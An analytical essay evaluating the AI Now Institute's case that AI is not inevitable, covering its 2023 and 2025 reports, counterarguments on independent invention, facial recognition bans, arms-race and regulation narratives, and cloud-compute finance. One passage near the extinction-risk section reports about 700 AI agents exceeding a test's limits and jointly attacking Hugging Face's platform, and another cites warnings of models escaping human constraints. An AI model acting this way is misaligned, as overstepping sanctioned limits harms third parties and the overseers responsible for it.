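# How the AI Now Institute challenges narratives of AI inevitability

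## The AI Now Institute and what it means by "inevitable"

The AI Now Institute is a US research and policy organisation that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence and the power of the companies that sell it. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West lead the institute, which began in 2017. In November 2021, Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection and competition agency), brought in several of the institute's members to advise her office on AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT during their last month there.

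The institute sets out most of its present argument in two reports. *AI Now 2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power* (Kak and Myers West, 2023), published in April 2023, aims to give strategic guidance on which policies would reduce the power of the largest technology companies, and which popular policies to drop because they leave that power intact. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), published in June 2025, offers community organisers as well as policymakers a strategy for regaining some say over the direction of AI.

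Both reports use "inevitable" to describe the belief that AI will continue on its present course whatever the public decides, which the institute wants to dispel. An account that presents AI this way is an inevitability narrative. Brennan and colleagues describe a "common sense" about AI that treats the technology as having its own momentum. They think this belief does practical damage. An official who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks) to arrive regardless has an excuse to do nothing about the systems already in use.

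### The argument in steps

The institute's argument starts with ownership. According to Brennan and colleagues, it became clear around 2012 that existing algorithms performed much better with more data and more compute (the chips, data centers and electricity that a model needs). Big Tech, usually meaning Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, already had an advantage in both. These companies moved fast to extend their lead, hired the people who knew how to use it, and came to dominate the prestigious machine-learning conferences. Large-scale AI, which means training very large models with very large amounts of data and compute, became the field's standard approach. The institute thinks it is no coincidence that this approach suits the companies that own the data and compute.

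If performance did rise with scale, then part of what looks like the companies' choice was a property of the algorithms, and other owners would probably have discovered it too. The record better supports the narrower claim that the companies decided how hard to pursue the gains from scale and who would own the results.

The next step in the argument concerns what keeps large-scale AI going. A data center needs land, a permit and power from the grid. State and local governments grant tax exemptions that the institute estimates total billions of dollars. Public agencies sign contracts, regulators decide whether to enforce the law, and workers and residents cooperate or resist. The 2025 report added that AI companies were losing money on every user they gained and so relied on subsidies and steady government work. This step is stronger for some kinds of support than for others, since a company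 with enough capital can build without a tax exemption but not without a permit.

The institute concludes from this that the public can refuse what depends on its choices. This step in the argument needs the most support. An outcome can depend entirely on choices and still be very hard to refuse, because many people would have to refuse it together. If one county turns a data center away, the developer may build it in the next. The institute's answer is to organise through unions, coalitions and legislation, though Brennan and colleagues admit that the industry has never had more resources and that the political setting has never been bleaker.

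### What changed between 2023 and 2025

In 2023 the AI Now Institute wrote that "there is nothing about artificial intelligence that is inevitable". It had just cited two examples, city bans on facial recognition and the way worker organising, journalism and advocacy had eroded the tech companies' reputation for doing good. The institute concluded that AI needed supervision. It argued that AI companies already had to obey existing law and should also have to show that they do no harm, much as the makers of food and medicine do. It also argued that certain uses, such as software that claims to read employees' emotions, should be banned altogether. The institute assumed throughout that AI would continue to develop, under tighter control.

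Two years later, supervision no longer seemed enough to Brennan and colleagues. They wrote that the fight against "tech oligarchy" cannot succeed without "rejecting the current industry trajectory around large scale AI", and called for innovation "without AI at the center" and a world of collective thriving "with or without AI". One reason was that newcomers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which in early 2023 had looked as though they might unsettle the incumbents, depended on Big Tech backers by 2025. Another was that they now saw AI being used to justify breaking up federal agencies and collecting citizens' data.

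It is not entirely clear how much of AI the institute rejects. The same report has a section titled "Another AI is possible", and the epilogue to its executive summary imagines AI that supports fair wages and protects employees from workplace hazards. The most consistent reading is that the institute rejects large-scale AI as a few companies now run it, but leaves room for AI on other terms. The report adds that these alternatives are not inevitable either.

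### Four claims inside one word

People who call AI inevitable may mean quite different things. Neither report separates these meanings, which makes the institute's evidence hard to judge. The division below is an outside analysis.

- Highly capable AI will be built somewhere in the world.
- AI will keep its present form, with very large models in the hands of a few companies.
- Workplaces and public services must adopt it.
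- The public must subsidise it and accept its costs.

A person can believe any one of these and deny the rest. Certainty that capable AI is coming is not, by itself, a reason to think a county should waive a data center's property tax. *The inevitability fetish*, a Substack essay by jodi7768, makes a related distinction between believing that nobody can stop AI, that nobody should, and that everyone should spread it as fast as possible. The essay compares AI to death, which is certain, though almost nobody treats that as a reason to hurry it along.

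The institute's evidence is most relevant to decisions about adopting and subsidizing AI. *Artificial Power* collects more than a decade of cases in which banks, employers, courts and immigration authorities used automated systems on people who could not opt out or contest a mistake. Such harm is a reason not to install a system, and an identifiable employer or agency makes that decision. Brennan and colleagues give the example of New York City's MyCity, which prompted a campaign against spending public money on flawed AI. Legislatures can likewise refuse to subsidize AI through tax exemptions.

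The evidence about the form of AI is incomplete. It shows that concentration suited the companies, but not that a university consortium or a public agency with the same chips would have built small models.

The institute offers very little on whether somebody will build highly capable AI. The 2025 report criticizes AGI as a nebulous term that is useful for marketing, but a vague term doesn't prevent engineers from building the technology. The report also lists AI systems' failures at basic tasks, but these are failures of models from 2025 and earlier. Both reports focus on the United States, whose laws do not determine what laboratories elsewhere do.

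### The case from independent invention

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, make the fullest case against the institute's view. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which reaches the bottom despite any barriers put in its way.

They offer two kinds of evidence. The first is that inventors working independently keep arriving at the same thing at nearly the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the modern process for smelting aluminum in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each developed a jet engine in the late 1930s. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones, Bell's the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the thirty-ninth.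 The sociologist Robert K. Merton, whom they quote, thought that multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science and that single ones needed explaining. The second kind of evidence is that isolated societies develop similar technologies and institutions. When Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, after more than 10,000 years of separation between the Old World and the New, he found irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army. They infer that a technology tends to appear soon after its prerequisites do, and they say AI fits this pattern. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that the compute for a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

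Barnett and colleagues also address the obvious counterexamples. The United States nearly gave up nuclear power, but coal and gas could replace it. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. Human cloning has stayed undeveloped, they argue, because any competitive advantage would take decades or centuries to show, and only one generation has passed since it became feasible. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it gives adopters a quick and overwhelming advantage, as AI would because it could in principle do any job.

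The founders have a commercial interest in this conclusion (the essay ends with a recruiting notice), but the history still has to be answered on its merits. One weakness is that the list includes only inventions that did appear. Technologies that people could have built but never did leave no patent filings, so the list cannot show how common they are. The GPT-4 example has a different problem. Nvidia's revenue measures chips that somebody decided to buy, so the prerequisite was itself partly a product of investment choices.

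Still, the essay makes a good case that highly capable AI will be built somewhere, and the institute has no real reply to it. The case is much weaker on what form that AI will take. By the essay's own account, people wrote on clay in Mesopotamia, papyrus in Egypt, bamboo in China and bark paper in Mesoamerica, depending on local conditions. The telephone example also doesn't show who should own the network.

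Competition should worry the institute more. If a country that declines AI quickly falls behind, adoption is no longer a free choice, which weakens the institute's case on a point where its evidence is otherwise strong. Barnett and colleagues accept that it may be possible to delay or regulate a technology. That would allow much of what the institute asked for in 2023, but probably not its outright rejection of the large-scale approach to AI in 2025.

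Other critics of the essay look for a middle position. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, argues that people can practise differential technological development (speeding up some technologies relative to others) even where they cannot permanently stop any of them. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that the essay treats humanity's poor coordination as permanent. Kulveit argues that a civilization that learned to act with intent could choose among possible inventions, but agrees that humanity cannot yet do this.

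### The facial recognition bans

The AI Now Institute recalls that the spread of facial recognition already seemed well underway in 2018, until local communities pressed officials into banning it in cities across the United States and abroad. This precedent is more modest than a halt to AI, and there are now several years of evidence to check it against.

In 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to prohibit its own government from using face surveillance, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban and Oversight Law*. Oakland and Boston passed similar measures. Portland, Oregon, went further in September 2020. Wray (2020), in *Portland bans private companies from using facial recognition technology*, reported a unanimous vote for two ordinances, one covering city departments and the other covering private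 companies, whose use of the technology no other city had restricted.

Enforcement had gaps from early on. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) found that some Massachusetts police believed they could still use facial recognition results from outside sources. Easthampton's police thought they could take them from other law enforcement agencies, and Northampton's thought they could take them from businesses as well, although an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer said that Northampton's law contained no such exception. San Francisco's police asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition...*. The department later admitted to getting around the ban six times and blamed two officers for most of it, as Biometric Update's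 *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reported. Six searches in about five years would be few for a big-city force and would suggest that the ban mostly held, but the advocacy group Secure Justice says in its lawsuit that the true number is higher.

Some bans were later replaced or weakened. Within about a year, Virginia replaced its ban on local police use with guidelines that permit broad use, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States*. San Francisco's ordinance is still law, but in March 2024 voters passed Proposition E, which widened police powers and loosened the rules on surveillance. 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?*, a local article very critical of the city, argued in July 2026 that the ban had become ineffectual. The Secure Justice suit was still running at the time.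 These reversals are awkward for the institute because they were public choices, just as the bans were.

Another limit of the bans is private use, as San Francisco's ordinance never applied to businesses. In New Orleans, the nonprofit Project NOLA runs a camera network that property owners pay to join, and it added facial recognition in 2022. Current Affairs' *"AI-Powered" Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*, an opinion piece from August 2026, cites an estimate of more than 5,000 cameras in the city by 2025. In a footnote to its claim about the bans, the 2023 report cites Tom Simonite's December 2021 Wired article "Face Recognition Is Being Banned—But It's Still Everywhere". That description still fitted four years later, when Pete Fussey, a professor at the University of Essex, used nearly the same words in WBHM's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void*,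 pointing to phones, airports and banking.

The institute can fairly answer that the technology spread where nobody had banned it. In its 2023 report, it blamed the absence of outright bans for the spread of facial recognition into cars and virtual reality. The institute thereby defends bans as a policy, but also concedes that city bans left the development and sale of the technology more or less alone. The precedent therefore supports the claim that a public service can refuse to adopt a system, but it is little evidence that anyone can stop the system from being built. Facial recognition is also an easy case by the Mechanize founders' test, since police have other ways to identify a suspect.

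As of 2026, facial recognition law in the United States varies by state and locality. Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, counted 15 states that limited police use by the end of 2024. *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), from the Security Industry Association, a trade body, lists 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions with laws specifically on the technology. Many such laws fall well short of a ban. Oregon's 2017 law, for example, covers only police body cameras. Congress has passed no general law, though EPIC's *Face Surveillance & Biometrics* page lists a September 2026 bill from Senator Ed Markey that would stop government use.

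Local refusals also continue. On February 5, 2026, more than 60 residents came to a five-hour meeting of Milwaukee's Fire and Police Commission, most of a year into a dispute over facial recognition. Morales and Gutierrez (2026), in *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee*, write that local law enforcement firmly favoured the technology. After the meeting, the police department banned it, though Holmes (2026), in *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it*, added "for now" to the headline.

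## The four narratives said to make AI look unstoppable

The residents at the Milwaukee meeting objected to one tool in one police department, but a government deciding whether to back large-scale AI hears much broader arguments. The first chapter of *Artificial Power* challenges four: that AGI is close, that the AI industry is too big to fail, that the United States must beat China, and that regulation blocks innovation. Brennan and colleagues treat these as sales pitches as much as beliefs, and ask who benefits when officials accept them.

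### AGI is close, so other goals can wait

AI companies tell investors and governments that AGI is only years or even weeks away, and that if one company doesn't build it, another will. The term AGI dates from 1997, when it distinguished hoped-for general machine intelligence from expert systems, programs that follow hand-written rules in one narrow field. OpenAI and others revived it in the 2010s. Its meaning is still loose. According to Brennan and colleagues, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defines AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

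The institute objects that a goal as large and vague as AGI outranks every other goal. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, dismissed the climate costs of data centers by arguing that people are badly set up to coordinate on climate change anyway, so AGI has the best chance of solving it. Similar reasoning surrounded DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. The argument was that if superintelligent AI is coming, somebody will have to take the government apart and rebuild it. AI companies gain investment, and engineers gain standing as experts on medicine, schools and work at the expense of the nurses, parents and employees who know those fields.

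Governments don't necessarily need the AGI story to support the AI industry, though. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an article on AI safety campaigners, reports that Trump administration officials have called imminent AGI a harmful distraction. The same administration has backed the industry's expansion throughout. Discrediting the idea of imminent AGI would therefore remove only one of the reasons for subsidies.

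Brennan and colleagues cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of AI, a scientific society, as evidence that AGI is not close. Of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This is decent evidence against the companies' confidence in 2025, but the question was only about scaling, and a researcher who doubted that scaling would be enough could still expect AGI soon by another method.

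They also cite a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration put a billion dollars into the Strategic Computing Initiative. The program aimed to advance AI in general, out of hope for new military capabilities and worry about Japan, and it failed even by its own goals. They see a lesson for today because progress was then also supposed to come from more computing power and data, without any revolutionary science. This is in tension with their own account of how much scale has since improved AI. The program shows that a government can waste a billion dollars on a promise about AI, but it doesn't show that scaling fails.

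### AI's capability record since 2025

The technical claims in *Artificial Power* have become outdated much faster than its political ones. Brennan and colleagues dismissed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as testing a very narrow ability to answer clear, closed-ended questions. When the test's hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, had declared the tier saturated.

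They were right that FrontierMath's questions are closed, but models now also do research mathematics, which is more open. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September another internal system solved a Millennium Prize problem about the mathematics of fluids. Huxiu's *AI会杀死我们吗，为什么最懂的人现在最害怕？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why the people who know AI best fear it most, opens with that result.

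These results overturn the institute's claim that AI cannot create anything and can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made. The institute took this claim from the linguist Emily Bender, the political scientist Henry Farrell and others. An answer that mathematicians had failed to find in 80 years is new in any ordinary sense of the word. If it is a remix of known techniques, so is a great deal of human mathematics. The institute also cited Thomas Wolf, chief science officer of the AI company Hugging Face, who argued that the usual tests reward obedient students over systems able to challenge their own training data. Disproving Erdős partly meets that standard.

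The survey is harder to judge. AGI still has no agreed definition, and laboratories have introduced new training methods as well as scaling up, so the 76 percent may yet be right about scaling. But the survey is no longer a good reason for an official to expect slow progress.

The institute never meant its claim about power to depend on how well the technology works, so better models don't refute it. Brennan and colleagues wrote that power would concentrate further in the same few hands if anyone did achieve AGI, and better models make that worry more pressing. They do more to weaken the chapter's argument that the public is paying for something of unproven value. A hospital or city loses little by refusing a product that doesn't work, but if the product is good, the institute has to show that the terms are bad enough to justify going without it.

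It can still do so in many cases. Mathematicians can check a proof, but a tenant rejected by screening software may never learn that a computer was involved, so success in mathematics is weak evidence about tenant screening. The arrival of AGI wouldn't make Schmidt's argument about the climate a good one either. A model might design a better battery, but people would still have to agree on who pays for it and where the power lines go.

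### AI is too big to fail

Companies make this argument mostly through what they ask for. By 2025 seven technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) made up more than 30 percent of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, in good part because of the AI boom. A bad year for AI would therefore hurt many pensions. National plans now depend on the industry too. The Department of Energy identified sixteen federal sites for rapid data center construction, and in April 2025 President Trump signed an order to expand coal mining, citing AI's electricity demand as a justification. Brennan and colleagues compare this support to the bailouts of banks and carmakers, but say the AI market is far more speculative.

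The institute also sees tech companies borrowing arguments from the "abundance" movement, whose best-known writers, Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, want to loosen the rules that make housing and clean energy slow to build. AI companies can make the same case for any kind of power plant. The institute calls this an uneasy alliance, which seems fair, since Klein and Thompson want to nearly eliminate fossil fuels and some of the new plants would burn them. The gains go mostly to the companies that own data centers, while taxpayers and electricity customers bear much of the risk.

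This narrative has the most truth of the four, as the institute more or less accepts, because companies have bet so much on scale that the outcome will move the whole stock market. But it is an argument about the cost of stopping, which grows with every subsidy, so anyone who took it seriously in 2025 had a reason to stop adding to the economy's dependence on AI companies. The narrative also stretches the comparison with banks. A large bank's failure threatens payments and deposits, but if an AI company fails, its data centers can keep running under another owner.

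### The United States must beat China

In 2023 the AI Now Institute listed a "geopolitical advantage" alongside data and compute as a source of Big Tech's dominance. Officials and executives had begun to describe AI companies as strategic assets that policy should boost and never restrain. Until then, industry figures had mainly used the argument defensively. According to Brennan and colleagues, they had cited the threat from China since the mid-2010s to oppose a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a broad AI accountability bill.

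Over the next two years, the same argument became a reason for the government to spend money and restrict trade. The institute calls this version "AI arms race 2.0". President Biden's administration limited exports of advanced chips to China, told federal agencies to adopt AI widely and made it easier to build new infrastructure. President Trump's administration repealed the conditions Biden had attached and declared a policy of global AI dominance. Both administrations pursued AI industrial policy, meaning government support for a national AI industry through subsidies, permits, purchases and trade rules.

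Companies adapted quickly. OpenAI argued that letting developers train on copyrighted work was a matter of national security, and Google dropped its long-standing ban on using its AI for weapons. But the race did not suit Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, because export controls closed a huge market to it. Nvidia began urging other governments to build their own "sovereign AI" on its hardware. The European Commission has since announced a €20 billion plan for "gigafactories", data centers with about 100,000 AI chips each.

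None of this answers the problem of competition that the Mechanize founders raised in their essay, which is that China may take the lead if the United States holds back alone. The institute replies that the narrative confuses Big Tech's dominance with American prosperity. It adds that such industrial policy will eventually weaken national security, and that well-made rules help new companies compete. These are reasonable points about who profits from the race, but they don't address what would happen if American laboratories stopped and Chinese ones did not. The institute cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that good models need less compute, but DeepSeek also shows how closely a rival can follow.

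How much the objection matters depends on the policy. China gains nothing of strategic value if an American state bans emotion-reading software at work, but it might gain a great deal if the United States gives up large-scale AI, as the institute seemed to want in 2025.

People who fear AI itself have a more direct answer: the rivals should slow down together. In a February 2026 interview carried by the Jakarta Post, *AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* (2026), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said he believes every head of a leading AI company wants to "disarm" but that investors would fire any who did so alone. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They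 give the same reason as Russell, that no company or country can easily slow down by itself. The institute's chapter on the arms race needs a comparable proposal but doesn't have one.

Such a plan depends on China, which has sent mixed signals. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chinese authorities, President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, all dismissed the latest warnings from American laboratories as fearmongering. But in November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping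 human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

An essay in a party journal makes it harder to tell Congress that China would never discuss limits. It doesn't commit Beijing to slowing down, though, and a country can have AI safety laws while still racing to build more capable systems.

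### Regulation blocks innovation

In 2023, AI companies said they wanted regulation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress it was essential. Brennan and colleagues note that fifteen months later he was lobbying against a minor safety provision.

The AI Now Institute treats SB 1047 as the turning point. The California bill would have made the largest AI companies document and review a narrow class of very advanced models, and much of the industry fought it. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then gave it lukewarm support, writing that its benefits probably outweighed its costs but that the company was not certain. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about the harm it might do to the "innovation economy", and he vetoed it in September 2024. The institute thinks the fight made it far more common to present regulation as opposed to innovation. Trump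 revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and even the European Union dropped a planned directive on liability for AI. This benefits companies that can keep selling products without first showing that they are safe.

But three large states have since passed laws roughly like the one Newsom vetoed. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the first two. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois passed its own law in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster,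 describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

The narrative therefore delayed this kind of law without preventing it, and the institute was too pessimistic about the veto. But the institute would hardly call the new laws a victory. They require companies to disclose and report, while letting them build much as before. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company the law covers. The institute also distrusts audits, and warned in its 2023 report that relying on outside evaluators shifts the job of finding harm away from the company that causes it.

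Amba Kak, the institute's co-director, made a similar complaint in August 2026, after Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims that it had knowingly designed addictive products that harm children. In Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026), she argued that fines and lawsuits come after the damage and that rules have to regulate the business model.

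### Do extinction warnings help the industry?

The institute also criticizes people who might seem to be its allies. Brennan and colleagues write that those who warn loudest of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, have done as much as anyone to accelerate the industry. They argue that such warnings make flawed systems sound all-powerful, which attracts customers and investors, and encourage the race with China, since nobody wants a rival to own so dangerous a tool. The warnings also draw attention away from harms that have already happened. The institute points out that most of the safety measures that followed were voluntary, and that companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI helped government safety institutes set their standards.

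In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who won a Right Livelihood Award that year, said that Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei market their systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves, to avoid liability under existing law. She called the result regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it.

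By then the dispute was very public. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added, in a thread that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, then spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Within days Amodei publicly called for slower progress.

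The blogger Scott Alexander gives the fullest reply to the charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), where he points out that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, more than half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 percent or higher. Most respondents were academics with no company affiliation. The institute says Big Tech dominates those conferences, and it could object to the survey on that ground. But it cites a survey of AI researchers itself to argue that AGI is far off, and it can't consistently treat them as authorities on that question alone.

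Alexander also shows that the fear of superintelligence predates OpenAI and Anthropic, since Amodei was already debating the danger in 2013. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs to avoid a catastrophic arms race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

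This is strong evidence that the warnings are sincere, and it seriously weakens Gebru's version of the charge. It weakens the institute's version less, because that version is about the warnings' effects. Hedley's story even supports the institute, because it shows a commercial question taking priority over a sincere worry inside the company. Amodei has cited the threat of authoritarian governments dominating AI as a reason to accelerate American leadership.

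The evidence on the effects of extinction warnings is mixed. The warnings have reached high office. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?* that one featured in a speech to the European Parliament. But Huang dismisses them, which he would have little reason to do if they were good for business, since no company has gained more from the AI boom than Nvidia. SB 1047 also fits the institute's argument poorly, because groups worried about catastrophic risk were among the bill's main backers and the industry fought it hard.

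Most of these people also don't think that AI's course is inevitable. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* presents a statement in favor of prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. One contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) thinks extinction is more likely than not, but says it "is not guaranteed" and calls for an international ban on building more powerful systems. Such a ban would restrict Big Tech more than anything in the state laws would.

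The institute's most recent position is narrower than its 2025 charge and easier to defend. In November 2026 its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, contributed to a WIRED article, *The AI Safety Debate Has Lost the Plot*. According to the summary on the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, she separated real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction and pointed to the established standards and methods of risk assessment. Her demand for evidence is reasonable, since estimates of the chance of extinction rest largely on judgment. But risk assessment works best on failures that engineers can observe or model, and nobody can test for an extinction. The lack of an accepted method leaves the size of the risk unknown and doesn't show that it is small.

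The two camps come close to agreeing about failures that can be observed. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents went beyond the limits of a test and jointly attacked Hugging Face's platform. People who fear extinction read this as an early loss of control. Boyan Milanov, a research scientist at the institute, told the New York Times in October that AI companies are responsible for failing to apply standard cybersecurity protocols. Either reading supports making containment a legal duty. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, had already combined the two readings in the group's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), which calls for strict regulation to hold companies accountable for harm already done and to prevent more.

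## Who controls the AI market and who bears its risks

Legislators need to know which companies control AI technology before they can hold AI companies responsible for harm, because the company that sells an AI product often runs it on another company's machines. The AI Now Institute bases its economic argument on this dependence. It expects data center owners to profit whichever AI products succeed, and the public to pay much of the cost if too few products succeed.

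### How spending returns to the owners of compute

In 2023 the AI Now Institute attributed Big Tech's lead partly to data and partly to computing power. The companies that tracked people's behavior most widely had more data for building consumer products, and they bought other companies to get more. Only a handful of companies ran their own computing infrastructure, and even Microsoft was rationing servers among its AI teams so it could run GPT-4. The institute called AI startups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" because they rented servers from the large companies and mostly hoped to be bought by one of them.

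The second chapter of *Artificial Power* describes how money moves between AI developers and cloud companies. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic needs compute to train a model, and more each time somebody uses it. It buys most of this from hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The hyperscaler invests in the developer, the developer commits to spending on the hyperscaler's cloud, and part of the investment comes back as revenue. The hyperscaler also keeps its shares in the developer. Brennan and colleagues conclude that selling cloud services is the quickest way to profit from AI, since the hyperscaler earns money on every chatbot answer, whether or not the answer is useful.

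The AI Now Institute's main example is Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI got cheap access to Microsoft's cloud, and in return promised to spend billions of dollars there and share its future revenue. By mid-2025 OpenAI could buy compute elsewhere, but Microsoft was still entitled to 20 percent of its revenue and to future profits of up to $92 billion. Microsoft also had access to OpenAI's intellectual property and the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to other businesses through the cloud.

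The two companies have since loosened these terms. Microsoft (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* that OpenAI may now sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of how far its technology advances. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models until 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. Exclusivity helped Microsoft's cloud sales early in the AI boom, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

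OpenAI is still tied to hyperscalers, but now to more of them. Microsoft received a 27 percent stake when OpenAI became a for-profit business, and Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion, as Quartz (2026) reported. In June, Myers West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* that OpenAI had agreed to spend $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $38 billion with Amazon.

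She and others call such deals circular, which is only partly right. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists what Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity: at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic by April 2025, so most of the $110 billion has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors rather than from Amazon's own investment.

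### Why a cheaper model changed little

For a few days in January 2025, DeepSeek looked like a threat to this arrangement. It had released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the compute cost, and Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17 percent in a day, but Amazon's, Meta's and Apple's rose.

Brennan and colleagues think the hyperscalers gain whether compute is scarce or cheap. If it stays scarce, they control the supply. If it becomes cheap, they can deliver the same products at lower cost, and customers find more uses for them. Economists call this second effect the Jevons paradox, in which people who can use a resource more efficiently may use more of it in total. The institute adds that the best models still take enormous amounts of compute, and that DeepSeek is widely thought to have trained its model partly on the output of an OpenAI model.

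This argument covers nearly every outcome, which is a reason to be a little suspicious of it. But it leaves out the case where prices fall faster than use grows. Total spending on compute would then shrink, and companies that built data centers expecting higher prices would lose money.

So far, demand has grown fast enough for Anthropic to cover its computing costs. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose 1,300 percent in the first half of 2026, to $16.28 billion, while the cost of serving its customers rose only 135 percent, to $2.4 billion. Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. Together, these costs equaled about 74 percent of revenue. The AI Now Institute was right that efficiency would not reduce the total demand for compute. It expected the hyperscalers to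 capture the gain from efficiency, but Anthropic seems to have kept much of it and spent it on new models.

### What one tax exemption costs

The public pays for some of this growth through tax exemptions. A 2019 Indiana law exempts data centers from sales tax on equipment and electricity for up to fifty years. Indiana Michigan Power, a local utility, estimated that a 1,000-megawatt data center would pay $492.6 million a year for power. At Indiana's 7 percent sales tax rate, the state would forgo about $34.5 million a year on that electricity, or $1.7 billion over fifty years.

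The calculation assumes that the bill never changes and that a dollar in fifty years is worth as much as a dollar now. Discounting future revenue at 5 percent a year makes the electricity exemption worth about $630 million today. The calculation also leaves out equipment. Brennan and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt facility costs up to $1.4 billion up front. If a center ten times larger cost ten times as much, and half of that went on equipment that would otherwise be taxed, the exemption would save the owner another $490 million before the center opened.

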